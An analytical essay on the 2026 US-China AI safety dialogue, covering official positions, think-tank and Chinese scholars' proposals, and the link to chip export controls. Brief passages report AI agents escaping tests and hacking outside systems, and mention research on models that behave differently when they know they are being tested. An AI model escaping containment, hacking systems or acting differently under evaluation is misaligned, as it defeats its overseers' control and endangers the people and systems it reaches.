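Bessent's argument depends on the size of the American lead, which is difficult to measure. The Fudan researchers cite Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March on Arena, a public ranking of models. According to the same report, private investment in American AI is about 23 times China's. Chinese scholars have an obvious reason to prefer the first figure, which also predates the alarm over Mythos. Mythos suggested that models with similar general ability can differ greatly in a dangerous speciality such as hacking. Still, if the lead is what keeps Chinese officials interested, their interest should fade as Chinese companies catch up. The United States would then have the least influence over China's models when those models were most dangerous.

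Trump's argument has a different weak point, his claim that China has no restrictions. Xiao Qian, a deputy dean of Tsinghua University's institute for the international governance of AI, responded the day after the CBS interview that China had already built a fairly complete system of AI regulation, with special rules for newer products such as human-like chatbots and AI agents. She added that competition in AI did not have to be zero-sum. Her comments appear in Global Times' Chinese-language report on the interview, *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026).

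Xiao's examples are enough to show that Trump's unqualified statement was wrong, since a country can evidently regulate AI in some ways and remain competitive. But Global Times is a state newspaper, and the examples concern particular products. They do not establish that China restricts the training of frontier models, which is closer to what many Americans mean by guardrails.

The president's worry about falling behind is also an argument against rules that bind only Americans, but a much weaker one against rules that bind both countries. A reciprocal limit would be an obvious way to address his fear that China will accept none, yet neither he nor Bessent has publicly proposed one. Winning the AI race would also not obviously reduce the risk of losing control of AI, since an American model could escape its operators as easily as a Chinese one.

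Bessent told CNBC that his responsibility was to find the combination that gave "the most innovation and the highest level of safety", and Trump says AI's bad elements need managing. They think good management at home and an exchange of information abroad will be enough, and that heavier rules would sacrifice definite benefits to avoid uncertain harms. This position is coherent as long as the harms stay small enough for companies and agencies to handle one at a time.

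### The Chinese case for talking as equals

China's foreign ministry linked AI development with risk from the start, whereas American officials had spoken mostly of guardrails. In May, the ministry's Guo Jiakun called for both developing and governing AI to advance human progress and the common welfare of the international community. Guo's wording implies that the two countries are equals with joint duties to everyone else, and it does not mention which is ahead.

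Guo went further on 28 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, when a journalist asked whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. He answered that China wanted the UN to be the main channel and favoured a "fair and equitable" global system, but was willing to keep talking to the United States, through the dialogue and in other ways. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that he called the talks integral to "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", based on respect, fairness and reciprocity.

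"Strategic stability" comes from nuclear arms control, where it describes a balance in which neither side has a reason to strike first. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that the American government took up the term in February 2026 and that the two governments agreed at the May summit to add "constructive". Chinese officials now apply the longer phrase to the whole relationship, including trade, and use it to promise that rivalry will stay within limits that both sides can predict.

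Guo's framing gives China a reason to continue the AI talks even if they achieve little on AI, because regular contact is part of the stability Xi wants. It also exposes the talks to disputes over other issues. If the talks rest on respect and fairness, China can say that a new American restriction has undermined the basis for them. China did not go that far in November, when Xi met Trump three days after the United States tightened its chip rules.

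On 1 June, People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, published a commentary on AI cooperation that opened with the prospect of the two countries advancing AI development and governance together. Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) interprets the commentary as a conditional offer. The terms Guo stated in September probably indicate what the conditions are: equal treatment and an end to what Chinese officials regard as unfair restrictions. The Fudan researchers write more bluntly that China seems willing to discuss AI safety but is unlikely to accept conditional American approval of sales in place of fair market access. They call chips the most readily verifiable test of whether either side is sincere.

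Xi set out China's wider ambition in July at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. He presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI and promised training programmes for developing countries. He also criticised countries that put their own security above that of others. According to Quartz (2026), listeners took this as a reference to American export controls. At the conference, 29 countries joined a new organisation for AI cooperation based in Shanghai. Quartz describes it as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative with 35 members.

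Xi was less pointed in November, when he hosted the APEC leaders and Trump was about to arrive. He called for open trade and open development of technology without naming export controls, Nvidia or the United States. George Chen of The Asia Group nonetheless heard a clear message that China wanted the world to see it as a partner in technology, in contrast to a more restrictive United States (Kurtenbach and Castillo, 2026, *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade*). A dialogue with Washington is useful in itself for this purpose, because it shows other governments that China is one of the two countries that any arrangement on AI has to include.

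### Why China asked for technical talks

In July, Reuters reported that China wanted the coming talks to involve technical rather than political engagement on AI. One source said officials in Beijing would spend the next month working out which ministries should send people. China's preference for technical talks was close to a reversal of its position in Geneva, where the Americans had brought the technical experts while China's diplomats had wanted to discuss export controls.

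Quartz's summary of the Reuters report gives no reason for the change, but Mythos is a plausible one. Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, says in the DigiChina forum that official China at first treated the model as American hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. She says this scepticism gave way to concern that American firms might develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from Chinese users, while China's telecoms networks, infrastructure and logistics systems remained exposed to them. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and communication in a crisis.

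A government with that worry would want to know what the newest models can do to a telephone network, how quickly the weaknesses can be repaired, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Diplomats are poorly placed to ask these questions or judge the answers. In 2024, before Mythos, the Chinese delegation had less to lose by spending the meeting on chips.

A narrow technical agenda may have appealed to Beijing for other reasons. It would give American officials fewer chances to complain about Chinese conduct, such as the "distillation" of American models, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. The White House had accused actors based mainly in China of doing this on an industrial scale. A narrow agenda would also make it harder for Bessent to turn a discussion of best practices into one about American values. Because China is some months behind, its specialists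 would probably learn more from such an exchange than they gave away, which is also a reason for American caution.

There is little evidence that China got what it asked for. A vice-premier led its side in New York, during trade talks. Four days after the September agreements were announced, Guo described the dialogue in thoroughly political terms. Perhaps the ministries that deal with technology wanted one kind of meeting and the foreign ministry another, or perhaps the technical work was to follow once the leaders had approved the dialogue. Rubio's mention in November of conversations "at a technical level" is weak evidence for the second explanation.

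### Problems with the Chinese position

Chinese officials say that the UN should lead on AI, yet they are also negotiating privately with the United States and have helped to found their own organisation in Shanghai. Guo replies that the dialogue with the United States is "an important pathway towards AI for good and for all", meaning that other countries gain when the two largest AI powers settle their differences. This argument is persuasive for measures such as accident warnings, which could protect people everywhere, but less so for technical standards, which the two governments could agree between themselves and then present to everyone else.

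Xi's support for open-source AI is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the talks. Chinese companies release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone, including a criminal, can download, run and alter. The developer cannot take them back. Quartz reports that Chinese authorities have been discussing limits on overseas access to the most capable Chinese models, at about the time Xi was praising openness in Shanghai. The two positions are compatible if China means to publish most models and hold back a few dangerous ones, but Xi does not seem to have made that distinction in public.

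Lee also sees a conflict between caution and ambition. Beijing views AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, as a chance to leap ahead of the United States. She expects it to write rules for them while speeding up their use. In her answer to Trump, Xiao in effect defends this approach by saying that regulation and healthy competition can go together. Bessent says something similar about innovation and safety, but neither of them explains which aim should take priority when the two conflict.

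China's demand for equal standing is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's claim that the talks exist because China is behind. In the Fudan researchers' reading, however, Bessent publicly accepted China as a peer when he called the two countries "AI superpowers" and proposed joint guardrails. Bessent would presumably disagree, but his words can be read either way.

### Where the two cases overlap

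The two governments' strongest shared concern is the danger from non-state actors. Bessent wants to keep powerful models from them, and the Fudan researchers say that both countries have a national security interest in stopping terrorists and criminal networks from using AI for attacks. Lee's account of Chinese fears about exposed networks also supports this view. Each government can pursue this aim before deciding whether to trust the other's intentions, but it will still have to decide how much to reveal about its own weaknesses.

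Both governments also say they want to avoid misunderstandings. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), Xinhua's report on Bessent's speech at a dinner in November, covers his remarks on shared risks and on preventing misunderstandings between the two systems but omits his warning about illusions. At the same dinner, Xie Feng, China's ambassador, said that cooperation might not resolve every challenge but that "none can be resolved without it". *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that both men spoke of "reciprocity".

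Bessent and Guo probably did not mean the same thing by "reciprocity". Bessent wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", and much of his speech concerned American dependence on imports and access to Chinese markets. Guo's formula replaces balance with respect and fairness, and Chinese officials use it to object to American restrictions. The shared word makes a joint text easier to write, but the difference in meaning may make it harder to carry out.

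The two sides' language is even closer on human control. Bessent said he wants to keep human judgement "firmly in command" of AI, and nine days later Xi told Trump that AI should always remain under human control. Neither said what a company or a ministry would have to do differently.

Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call there for human control. The contrast is real, but their remarks also overlapped a good deal. Trump wanted AI's bad elements managed carefully. Xi called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth", urged the other APEC economies to use more AI in their industries, and offered $20 million for cooperation within the group. In their public statements on the dialogue, neither government has asked the other to slow down.

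Neither government has hurried. Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but the first took place after about eighteen. The delay suggests that both governments valued having a dialogue more than anything they expected to learn at its first session.

Washington and Beijing are much further apart in their aims for the rest of the world. Bessent hopes to spread American practices and values, while Guo wants the UN to be the main channel. Trump was not offering to submit American companies to international rules, whichever word he used in Shenzhen. The two governments can leave this disagreement out of bilateral meetings for some time. It will return if they agree on how to test models and then have to decide who should ask other countries to adopt the method.

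They also disagree about who needs the talks more. Bessent says Chinese officials are interested because they are behind, while Chinese commentators said in the summer that Trump wanted talks because the United States feared losing its lead. Each account makes the dialogue easier to defend at home, but both will become a problem once one government has to give something up, because each has told its public that the other side has more to gain.

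## Supporters and critics outside government

Analysts, scholars and legislators have argued about the talks since they were first reported in May. They disagree mostly about where the talks should lead, and few oppose any dialogue on AI. Specialists at several American think tanks, and the Chinese scholars who have written on the subject, want a modest exchange of knowledge about safety. Critics of China fear that the exchange will grow into an agreement that only the United States keeps. Others think an exchange is too little, because the danger comes from the speed of the AI race.

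Opinion on the talks does not follow party lines. After the Beijing summit, Semafor collected the views of three senators. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's approach. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected the talks to involve intellectual property theft.

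### Talks without a bargain

On the eve of the summit, Singer argued for narrow talks. He thought they could succeed where the Geneva talks had failed because Chinese researchers had begun to take the worst risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, had built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. One laboratory's work is weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe, but it suggests that China has people who could hold the technical conversation the Americans wanted in 2024.

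Singer would begin with ways of testing a model before its release. He compares this to crash-testing cars, but notes that a model keeps changing after release, as developers update it and users discover new abilities. Officials could discuss how to organise a red team, which tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. They would not share their methods for extracting sensitive data from models, or any specialist knowledge of biology that could make a model more dangerous. Singer wants American companies to advise on what is safe to reveal, but warns officials that the companies have their own interests.

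A colleague of his at Carnegie, Sheehan (2026), develops the reasoning more fully in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calling the approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government reduces the risks from its own companies' models because it believes its own security requires this, whatever the other does. The most important decisions therefore happen inside each country. Talks can still make both sides better at safety and give each a clearer idea of what the other is doing. Without that knowledge, Sheehan thinks, leaders will assume that the other country has given up on safety in order to win.

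If Chinese officials claim to take a risk very seriously, the Americans need not trust them, because a detailed conversation often makes it obvious whether people have thought hard about a problem and worked on it. Sheehan admits that this does not guarantee that the officials will act.

Some knowledge about safety also makes models more capable. Sheehan would share a technique if it improves safety far more than capability. For example, he would give even an adversary a hypothetical technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Officials would have to judge real techniques without such exact figures. Where that is too hard, he suggests they discuss general approaches to testing instead.

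Sheehan also thinks Americans can learn from how China regulates AI. Chinese regulators require registration and testing, and experts from companies, universities and government write the technical standards. In his view, this system has not dramatically slowed innovation. He would not copy it, because parts of it conflict with American ideas about free speech and state power.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt Sheehan's framework. They argue that the talks should not be a negotiation, and that neither government should adopt a test or hold back a model because the other has promised to do the same. Their example is Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans would stay in control of nuclear weapons. They say the two sides negotiated when and how to announce this policy, but each had already decided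 on it for its own reasons.

They would leave three disputed subjects off the agenda: export controls, China's support for open-source models, and Chinese access to the best American models. Officials could discuss how to make open models more secure, which is an unsolved technical problem. But Chinese officials would see American pressure to restrict such models as an attempt to hold back their companies, and the Trump administration encourages open models at home.

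Access to American models divides even the supporters of talks. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that any such access is now politically impossible in Washington, but Triolo, the consultant, wrote in the DigiChina forum in May that the United States should at least consider a "protective umbrella" under which China could use the most advanced models to defend its infrastructure.

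Triolo had also suggested a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander said in July that this was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase. The incident channel announced in September came without published red lines.

### Talks as a source of intelligence

Former officials at an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July gave a less cooperative reason for talking. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" because it lets Americans see where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and where it succeeds and fails. She said that if the United States shut itself out, it could not understand China's vulnerabilities,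 "much less how to exploit it".

This argument suits a sceptical American audience because it holds even if Chinese officials are insincere. But making it in front of them would give them reason to say less, and they can also learn from the same meetings. Chu's case, like Sheehan's, therefore depends on how carefully the American side prepares.

### Modest hopes for November

The presidents had already announced the dialogue and the incident channel when Brookings held a public discussion on 6 October, so the speakers concentrated on how to begin. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which governments would first share limited information about incidents, some of it already public. They would share more over time before trying to negotiate detailed rules on what each must disclose.

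Sheehan suggested harder technical subjects, such as how to detect models that behave differently once they recognise that they are being tested, and how to build better sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model during a test. Sheehan and Chan hoped that the November meeting would make the talks a regular, structured dialogue and set up a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible.

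Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support for a dialogue, without institutions beneath it, "produces a channel, not a process". On this account, the Geneva channel lapsed mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it. Agencies with technical skill and authority over frontier models might have kept it going, but neither country yet had one. No account of a November session has been published, which makes the warning look well founded.

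### What Chinese scholars would discuss

Xiao Qian's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) makes an unusually complete Chinese case for talks. Xiao is the Tsinghua scholar who answered Trump's claim in November that China imposed no rules on AI. In September she divided the possible agenda into three kinds of risk, following the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science.

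She sees misuse by criminals and terrorists as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The governments could identify types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. Both ideas have implications beyond crime and terrorism, because a list of forbidden attacks would matter most if the two governments' own hackers followed it.

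Xiao proposes a joint technical working group on failures of the models themselves, which would meet regularly to compare testing methods, incident reports and release practices. To show why it is needed, she cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. The last group of risks covers AI's effects on society, including children, jobs and education. Xiao thinks these may be the easiest subjects for showing goodwill, although they have little to do with the dangers that led Bessent to join the talks.

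Xiao criticises both governments. The United States says it wants to discuss shared dangers, but it treats China's progress in AI as a threat and is adding restrictions. China kept asking for technical talks but had not published an agenda or specific aims, so Americans were setting most of the terms. She wants governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting, and researchers to be able to attend without fearing that it will cause problems with later travel or exchanges.

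Cai Cuihong of Fudan University attaches firmer conditions. In AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she argues that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. She supports exchanges on testing and incidents if they are mutual, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States had defined alone. She also says AI security should not become an excuse for restricting civilian products, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, and she wants developing countries included in the wider system of rules.

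Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wants broader talks. He would extend the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and add detailed methods for assessing risk. He would also have the two countries discuss employment, climate change and public health. In May, Xiao hosted a podcast with Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, Yao Xu of Fudan and a researcher from Alibaba. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), from the Center for International Security and Strategy, includes an outline listing their topics as AI in military early-warning systems, the safety of frontier models, open-source AI and the need for shared terms. The newsletter AI Safety in China cautions that such views are not official policy, though they influence the debate that produces it.

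The proposals overlap a good deal, especially on misuse and testing.

| Proposal | On the agenda | Off the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Testing for extreme risks, red teams | Chips for safety, a general truce in AI competition, sensitive technical details |
| Sheehan | New threats, tests for dangerous abilities, approaches to safety and regulation | Bargaining over chips |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, failures that could damage infrastructure | Export controls, open-source policy, access to American models |
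| Xiao | Misuse, malfunctions, incident contacts, children, jobs and education | No fixed list, but no new sanctions just before talks |
| Cai | Cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, infrastructure, nuclear command, crisis warnings | Security restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange |

Kimmel, the former diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety, to rate the chance of progress on twelve topics in official negotiations. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

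When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, the highest-ranked subjects were chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors, and nuclear risk. These results come from thirteen people in one man's professional circle, so they cannot settle the question. Still, those who had negotiated with China were more pessimistic than the others, as critics of the talks would expect.

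### The case against an agreement with China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that international limits on AI appeal to China for two reasons. China is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. It also expects American courts to enforce a treaty on American companies, while Communist Party officials let Chinese companies ignore it.

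As evidence, Dodge and Hochberg cite China's record on trade agreements, Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. They also describe a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into roughly four. A few months before the disclosure, China's premier had proposed a global plan for governing AI. Dodge and Hochberg regard such plans as a way for China to pose as the architect of the rules while it catches up.

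They also raise a practical objection. The same model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein, and an inspector would find no change in any stockpile when its use changed. They conclude that the United States should unilaterally deny China chips, tools and cloud access and move as fast as possible.

Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, is more willing to talk but expects as little from China. He says in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government sees a safety dialogue as a way to get the technology it needs. His evidence includes the complaints in Geneva about chips. He also cites Chinese military strategists, who believe that great powers use arms control to protect their advantages and that concessions hastened the Soviet Union's decline.

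McGuire adds that Chinese leaders never lived through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons before the crisis, but in 1963 they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Rather than wait for a similar scare over AI, he would tighten export controls until the American lead, which he put at eight months, grew to eighteen or twenty-four. He thinks China would then have good reason to want limits on American models, and would keep its side of a deal for fear of being caught.

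McGuire's plan to widen the American lead might make China race harder, since he says the fear of falling further behind drives Chinese policy. Kimmel points out that China appears to have done this with nuclear weapons, building towards parity when it could have negotiated from a weaker position. The lead is also hard to widen. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from 9 per cent in May, according to China Daily.

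The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes the conservative case for holding talks without signing an agreement. Its *AI Dialogue with China* cites two treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships, and the main naval powers built within those limits for about a decade. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and began to build freely, while its rivals had planned their fleets around the treaty. The Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, while others complied.

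An AI treaty would be vulnerable to both kinds of failure, because cheating would be easy and hard to detect. The institute nonetheless welcomes continuous dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels. It objects to Bessent's leading role, arguing that finance officials know little about AI safety and tend to want summit announcements, which could become commitments.

Several legislators share these suspicions. In May Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Bessent and other officials about the Communist Party's "long history of deception and non-compliance", according to his office's *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). MeriTalk reports that Senator Thom Tillis, also a Republican, said China had been "caught red handed" copying American models through distillation.

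John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said in November, when speaking about nuclear risk, that China had resisted joining any agreements. He still thought it important that Trump meet foreign leaders. The Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026) also records that he wanted to put chip controls into law so that they would outlast any one administration.

### The supporters' reply

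Most of the critics' evidence concerns treaties. Supporters of narrow talks are not proposing a treaty, so the talks would set no limits for China to violate. China could still lie about its tests or listen without contributing, but the United States would lose little if its officials shared only what was safe to share.

Kimmel addresses the record of broken promises by recalling Xi's 2015 visit to Washington, when the two governments pledged not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help their companies. The pledge soon failed because neither trusted the other to judge a hacker's intent. He accepts this and other complaints as fair, but denies that they make cooperation on safety hopeless. He argues that export controls have their own channel in the economic talks, and that the two countries will never agree on censorship, so the United States can only prepare its own defences. He sees room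 for cooperation on dangers that both countries want to avoid out of self-interest.

A commentary in Townhall (2026), an American conservative outlet, also argues that the two governments have a shared interest "even when there is no trust", because a dangerous model from a Chinese company threatens the Chinese government too. The commentary accepts that Chinese companies cheat, copy American models and steal chips.

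Despite his distrust, Banks ends up close to Sheehan, and their proposals differ less than their language. Banks thinks it is worth asking China to adopt a policy if the United States would want to adopt it alone, even knowing that China might cheat. Sheehan's parallel approach would pass this test almost by definition. However, Banks wants America to be first to build AI that can improve AI, while Sheehan worries about what such a race will do to safety.

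The claim that talks give China time or prestige is harder to dismiss. Kimmel says that long negotiations tend to preserve the status quo, which often suits China, and that both governments may want the appearance of talks more than the substance. Little happened in the seven months after the Beijing summit to refute this. The critics' fear that talks would bring relief from controls has not clearly come true, since the United States tightened its chip rules in November, while the dialogue was under way.

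### Why some want limits

Advocates of limits agree with the critics that an exchange of information will not restrain China, but add that it will not restrain the United States either. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, made its case for limits shortly before the September talks in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It argues that time is the scarcest resource. Researchers need time to learn how to control models that are improving faster than anyone's understanding of them, and, in the think tank's view, more chips or money cannot replace it.

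Competition uses up this time even when all the competitors see the danger. American companies compete with one another, as do Chinese companies, and the two countries also compete. A company that stops alone only falls behind. Better information may persuade its managers that the risk is real, but they will still expect their rivals to carry on. Bessent applied the same reasoning to governments on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

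The companies' behaviour is the best evidence for this argument. In July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked outside systems. Both paused training, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that models able to build their own successors would speed up progress beyond human control.

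OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace "as soon as possible", but neither company formally paused on its own. Both know more about the danger than any official who might brief them, yet that knowledge did not make them stop. For the same reason, the Center for American Progress rejects an American idea, reported by Reuters before the September meeting, to ask companies in both countries to police themselves and share information about cyberattacks.

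Its proposals are milder than this reasoning might suggest. It called for the governments to open an emergency line, agree on what counts as a genuine security threat, and set up a working group on ways to slow development. It also called for both to publish their research on keeping models under control, since no one benefits when a rival's model escapes control. It proposed that the presidents then issue a joint statement about loss of control. In September the presidents agreed to the emergency line, but their published texts do not define a security threat or mention slowing development.

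The centre does not expect a treaty soon, and neither it nor the employees' letter specifies how a slowdown would work. But the centre thinks China could be interested. A model that caused chaos across the country would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and the party probably fears haste by an American company more than haste by Chinese companies, which it believes it can control. This is a guess about Chinese thinking, though Xi's repeated remarks about human control are consistent with it.

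Around the start of September, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, posted two principles for the talks, which gave the centre some further encouragement. The first was to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that the United States should prove its rules apply to its own companies before asking China to accept any. The centre thinks the United States has mostly done so already. The Trump administration had delayed or restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI under an unpublished licensing system that exempted Chinese open-weight models.

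Others ask for more. Before the Beijing summit, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, called for "AI redlines" and raised the possibility of restrictions on superintelligent systems that nobody can control. He compared such limits to Cold War nuclear agreements, MeriTalk reports. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations makes the same comparison. He believes American chip controls have failed and the two countries should negotiate a safety agreement, according to The Wire China. The most specific proposal, Plan A, would have countries declare their computing power and pause the training of models by 2029.

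Kimmel calls this scheme "wide-eyed". China may see any such deal as a disguised attempt to contain it, and has been reluctant to accept the openness that arms control requires. At the October discussion at Brookings, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage. He replied, "The short answer is no." He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He would start with standards and guidelines.

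These are strong objections to a treaty in 2026, but they do not answer the argument about the race. Sheehan comes closest to conceding it when he says that his approach may prove insufficient and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. That would be difficult if years of talks had produced only an exchange of views. McGuire eventually wants binding limits. He differs from Sanders and Mallaby mainly in believing that China will not accept them until it is much further behind.

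### Four questions of fact

Much of this argument depends on questions that the talks will help answer, including whether the governments can keep safety separate from chips and trade. Singer and Sheehan insist that they must, McGuire thinks China will try to prevent it, and Xiao says new sanctions can spoil a technical meeting even if nobody mentions them.

Another question is whether an incident channel would work in an emergency. The channel has supporters in all three groups, but it would be of little use if nobody answered or if nobody believed the caller.

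They also disagree about whether a promise of human control over military AI changes what armed forces do. Sun would build on the existing promise about nuclear weapons. McGuire suspects that nuclear weapons are the only area where either country would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

The last question is whether rivals can share testing methods without spreading dangerous abilities, and whether they can verify each other's promises. Narrow talks require only safe sharing, but a binding limit on the most capable systems would also require reliable verification, which Dodge and Hochberg believe is almost impossible.

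## Whether safety can be kept apart from chips and trade

Most supporters of narrow talks want officials to discuss AI safety without bargaining over chips, but the two subjects have been hard to keep apart in 2026. The two governments gave the dialogue to the people who negotiate their trade disputes, and in November the United States moved to close one of the main routes by which Chinese companies obtain advanced computing power.

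### The chips-for-safety bargain

In a chips-for-safety deal, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips, and China would promise stronger safety measures in return. Chinese companies would get computing power they are short of, and American chipmakers would get customers. The United States would also gain some influence over models that its laws do not cover. China might promise to test every frontier model before release, or to withhold the weights of any model that could help an amateur attack a bank. Neither government appears to have published such an offer, so these terms are guesswork.

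Singer thinks the United States should reject such a deal in 2026 as it did in 2024. He does not argue this at length, but the rest of his article supplies a reason. If Chinese researchers already test for extreme risks, and if managing those risks is in China's own interest, the United States would be giving something up for what China ought to do anyway. Sheehan's "safety in parallel" leads to the same conclusion. Also, a government that expects a concession for adopting safety measures has a reason to delay the measures until it gets one.

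The exchange would also be uneven because Chinese companies could keep using the chips for years, even if their government soon dropped its promises. More computing power would let those companies train more capable models, which could increase the danger that the promises were supposed to reduce.

The best argument for the bargain starts from the fact that the United States already sells China advanced chips without getting safety commitments in return. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed it would refuse licences to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. It now judges applications case by case, under a rule in the Federal Register (2026). Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders and that shipments to China will not exceed half of what they ship to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must check chip samples. The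 buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries.

None of these conditions covers the safety of the models that buyers train with the chips. But they show that American officials can attach detailed conditions to a chip sale and have someone check them, so requiring safety testing would not need a new kind of law.

Remote access, in which a company rents computing power on chips in another country, would also answer the objection about time. If China breaks a promise, the operator of a data centre in Malaysia can disconnect a Chinese customer immediately, but chips already shipped to China cannot be recovered. Supporters of a deal could add that permission to use American chips will lose its value as Chinese chips improve, so the United States should trade it while China still wants it.

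This argument is stronger than its quick dismissals suggest, but it still has problems. Someone would have to establish that the promise had been broken. China would have to give a foreign government the power to shut down its leading laboratories, which is the dependence its chip policy is meant to end. A deal would also make safety commitments vulnerable to every later dispute over chips. If the United States tightened its controls for an unrelated reason, China could withdraw its commitments and blame the Americans.

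### The same negotiators

A Chinese commerce ministry statement of 28 September, reported in Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026), is the clearest evidence that the two subjects are connected. According to the ministry, He Lifeng and Bessent set up the AI dialogue as lead negotiators in the trade consultations. The ministry lists the dialogue and the incident channel among the results of those consultations, after coal imports and financial services and just before the extension of the tariff truce.

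The same two men therefore handle both subjects, but progress on one does not necessarily depend on progress on the other. The Geneva talks had no such tie to trade and still ran into the chip dispute.

The arrangement is practical because both governments want the trade talks to continue, so He and Bessent meet often and can discuss AI without anyone having to negotiate a separate meeting. But if the tariff truce collapses in January, the officials in charge of the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs, and the AI session could be cancelled along with a trade round.

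It also makes a swap easier. In Geneva the American officials could refuse to discuss export controls because they had come only to talk about risk. Bessent cannot easily tell He that trade restrictions are outside his remit. On a video call with Bessent in July, He complained about recent American trade curbs, according to Global Times. The first AI session still took place in September.

### Missing chips and missing orders

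China apparently did not ask for relief from export controls in exchange for AI talks at the Beijing summit, the natural place to do so, judging by Greer's account and the published readouts. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to reduced urgency in Beijing, since China was speeding up its drive to make its own technology. The two governments still agreed to hold an AI dialogue. This is probably the year's best evidence that safety can be kept apart from chips and trade, though it comes from public accounts and officials may have said more in private.

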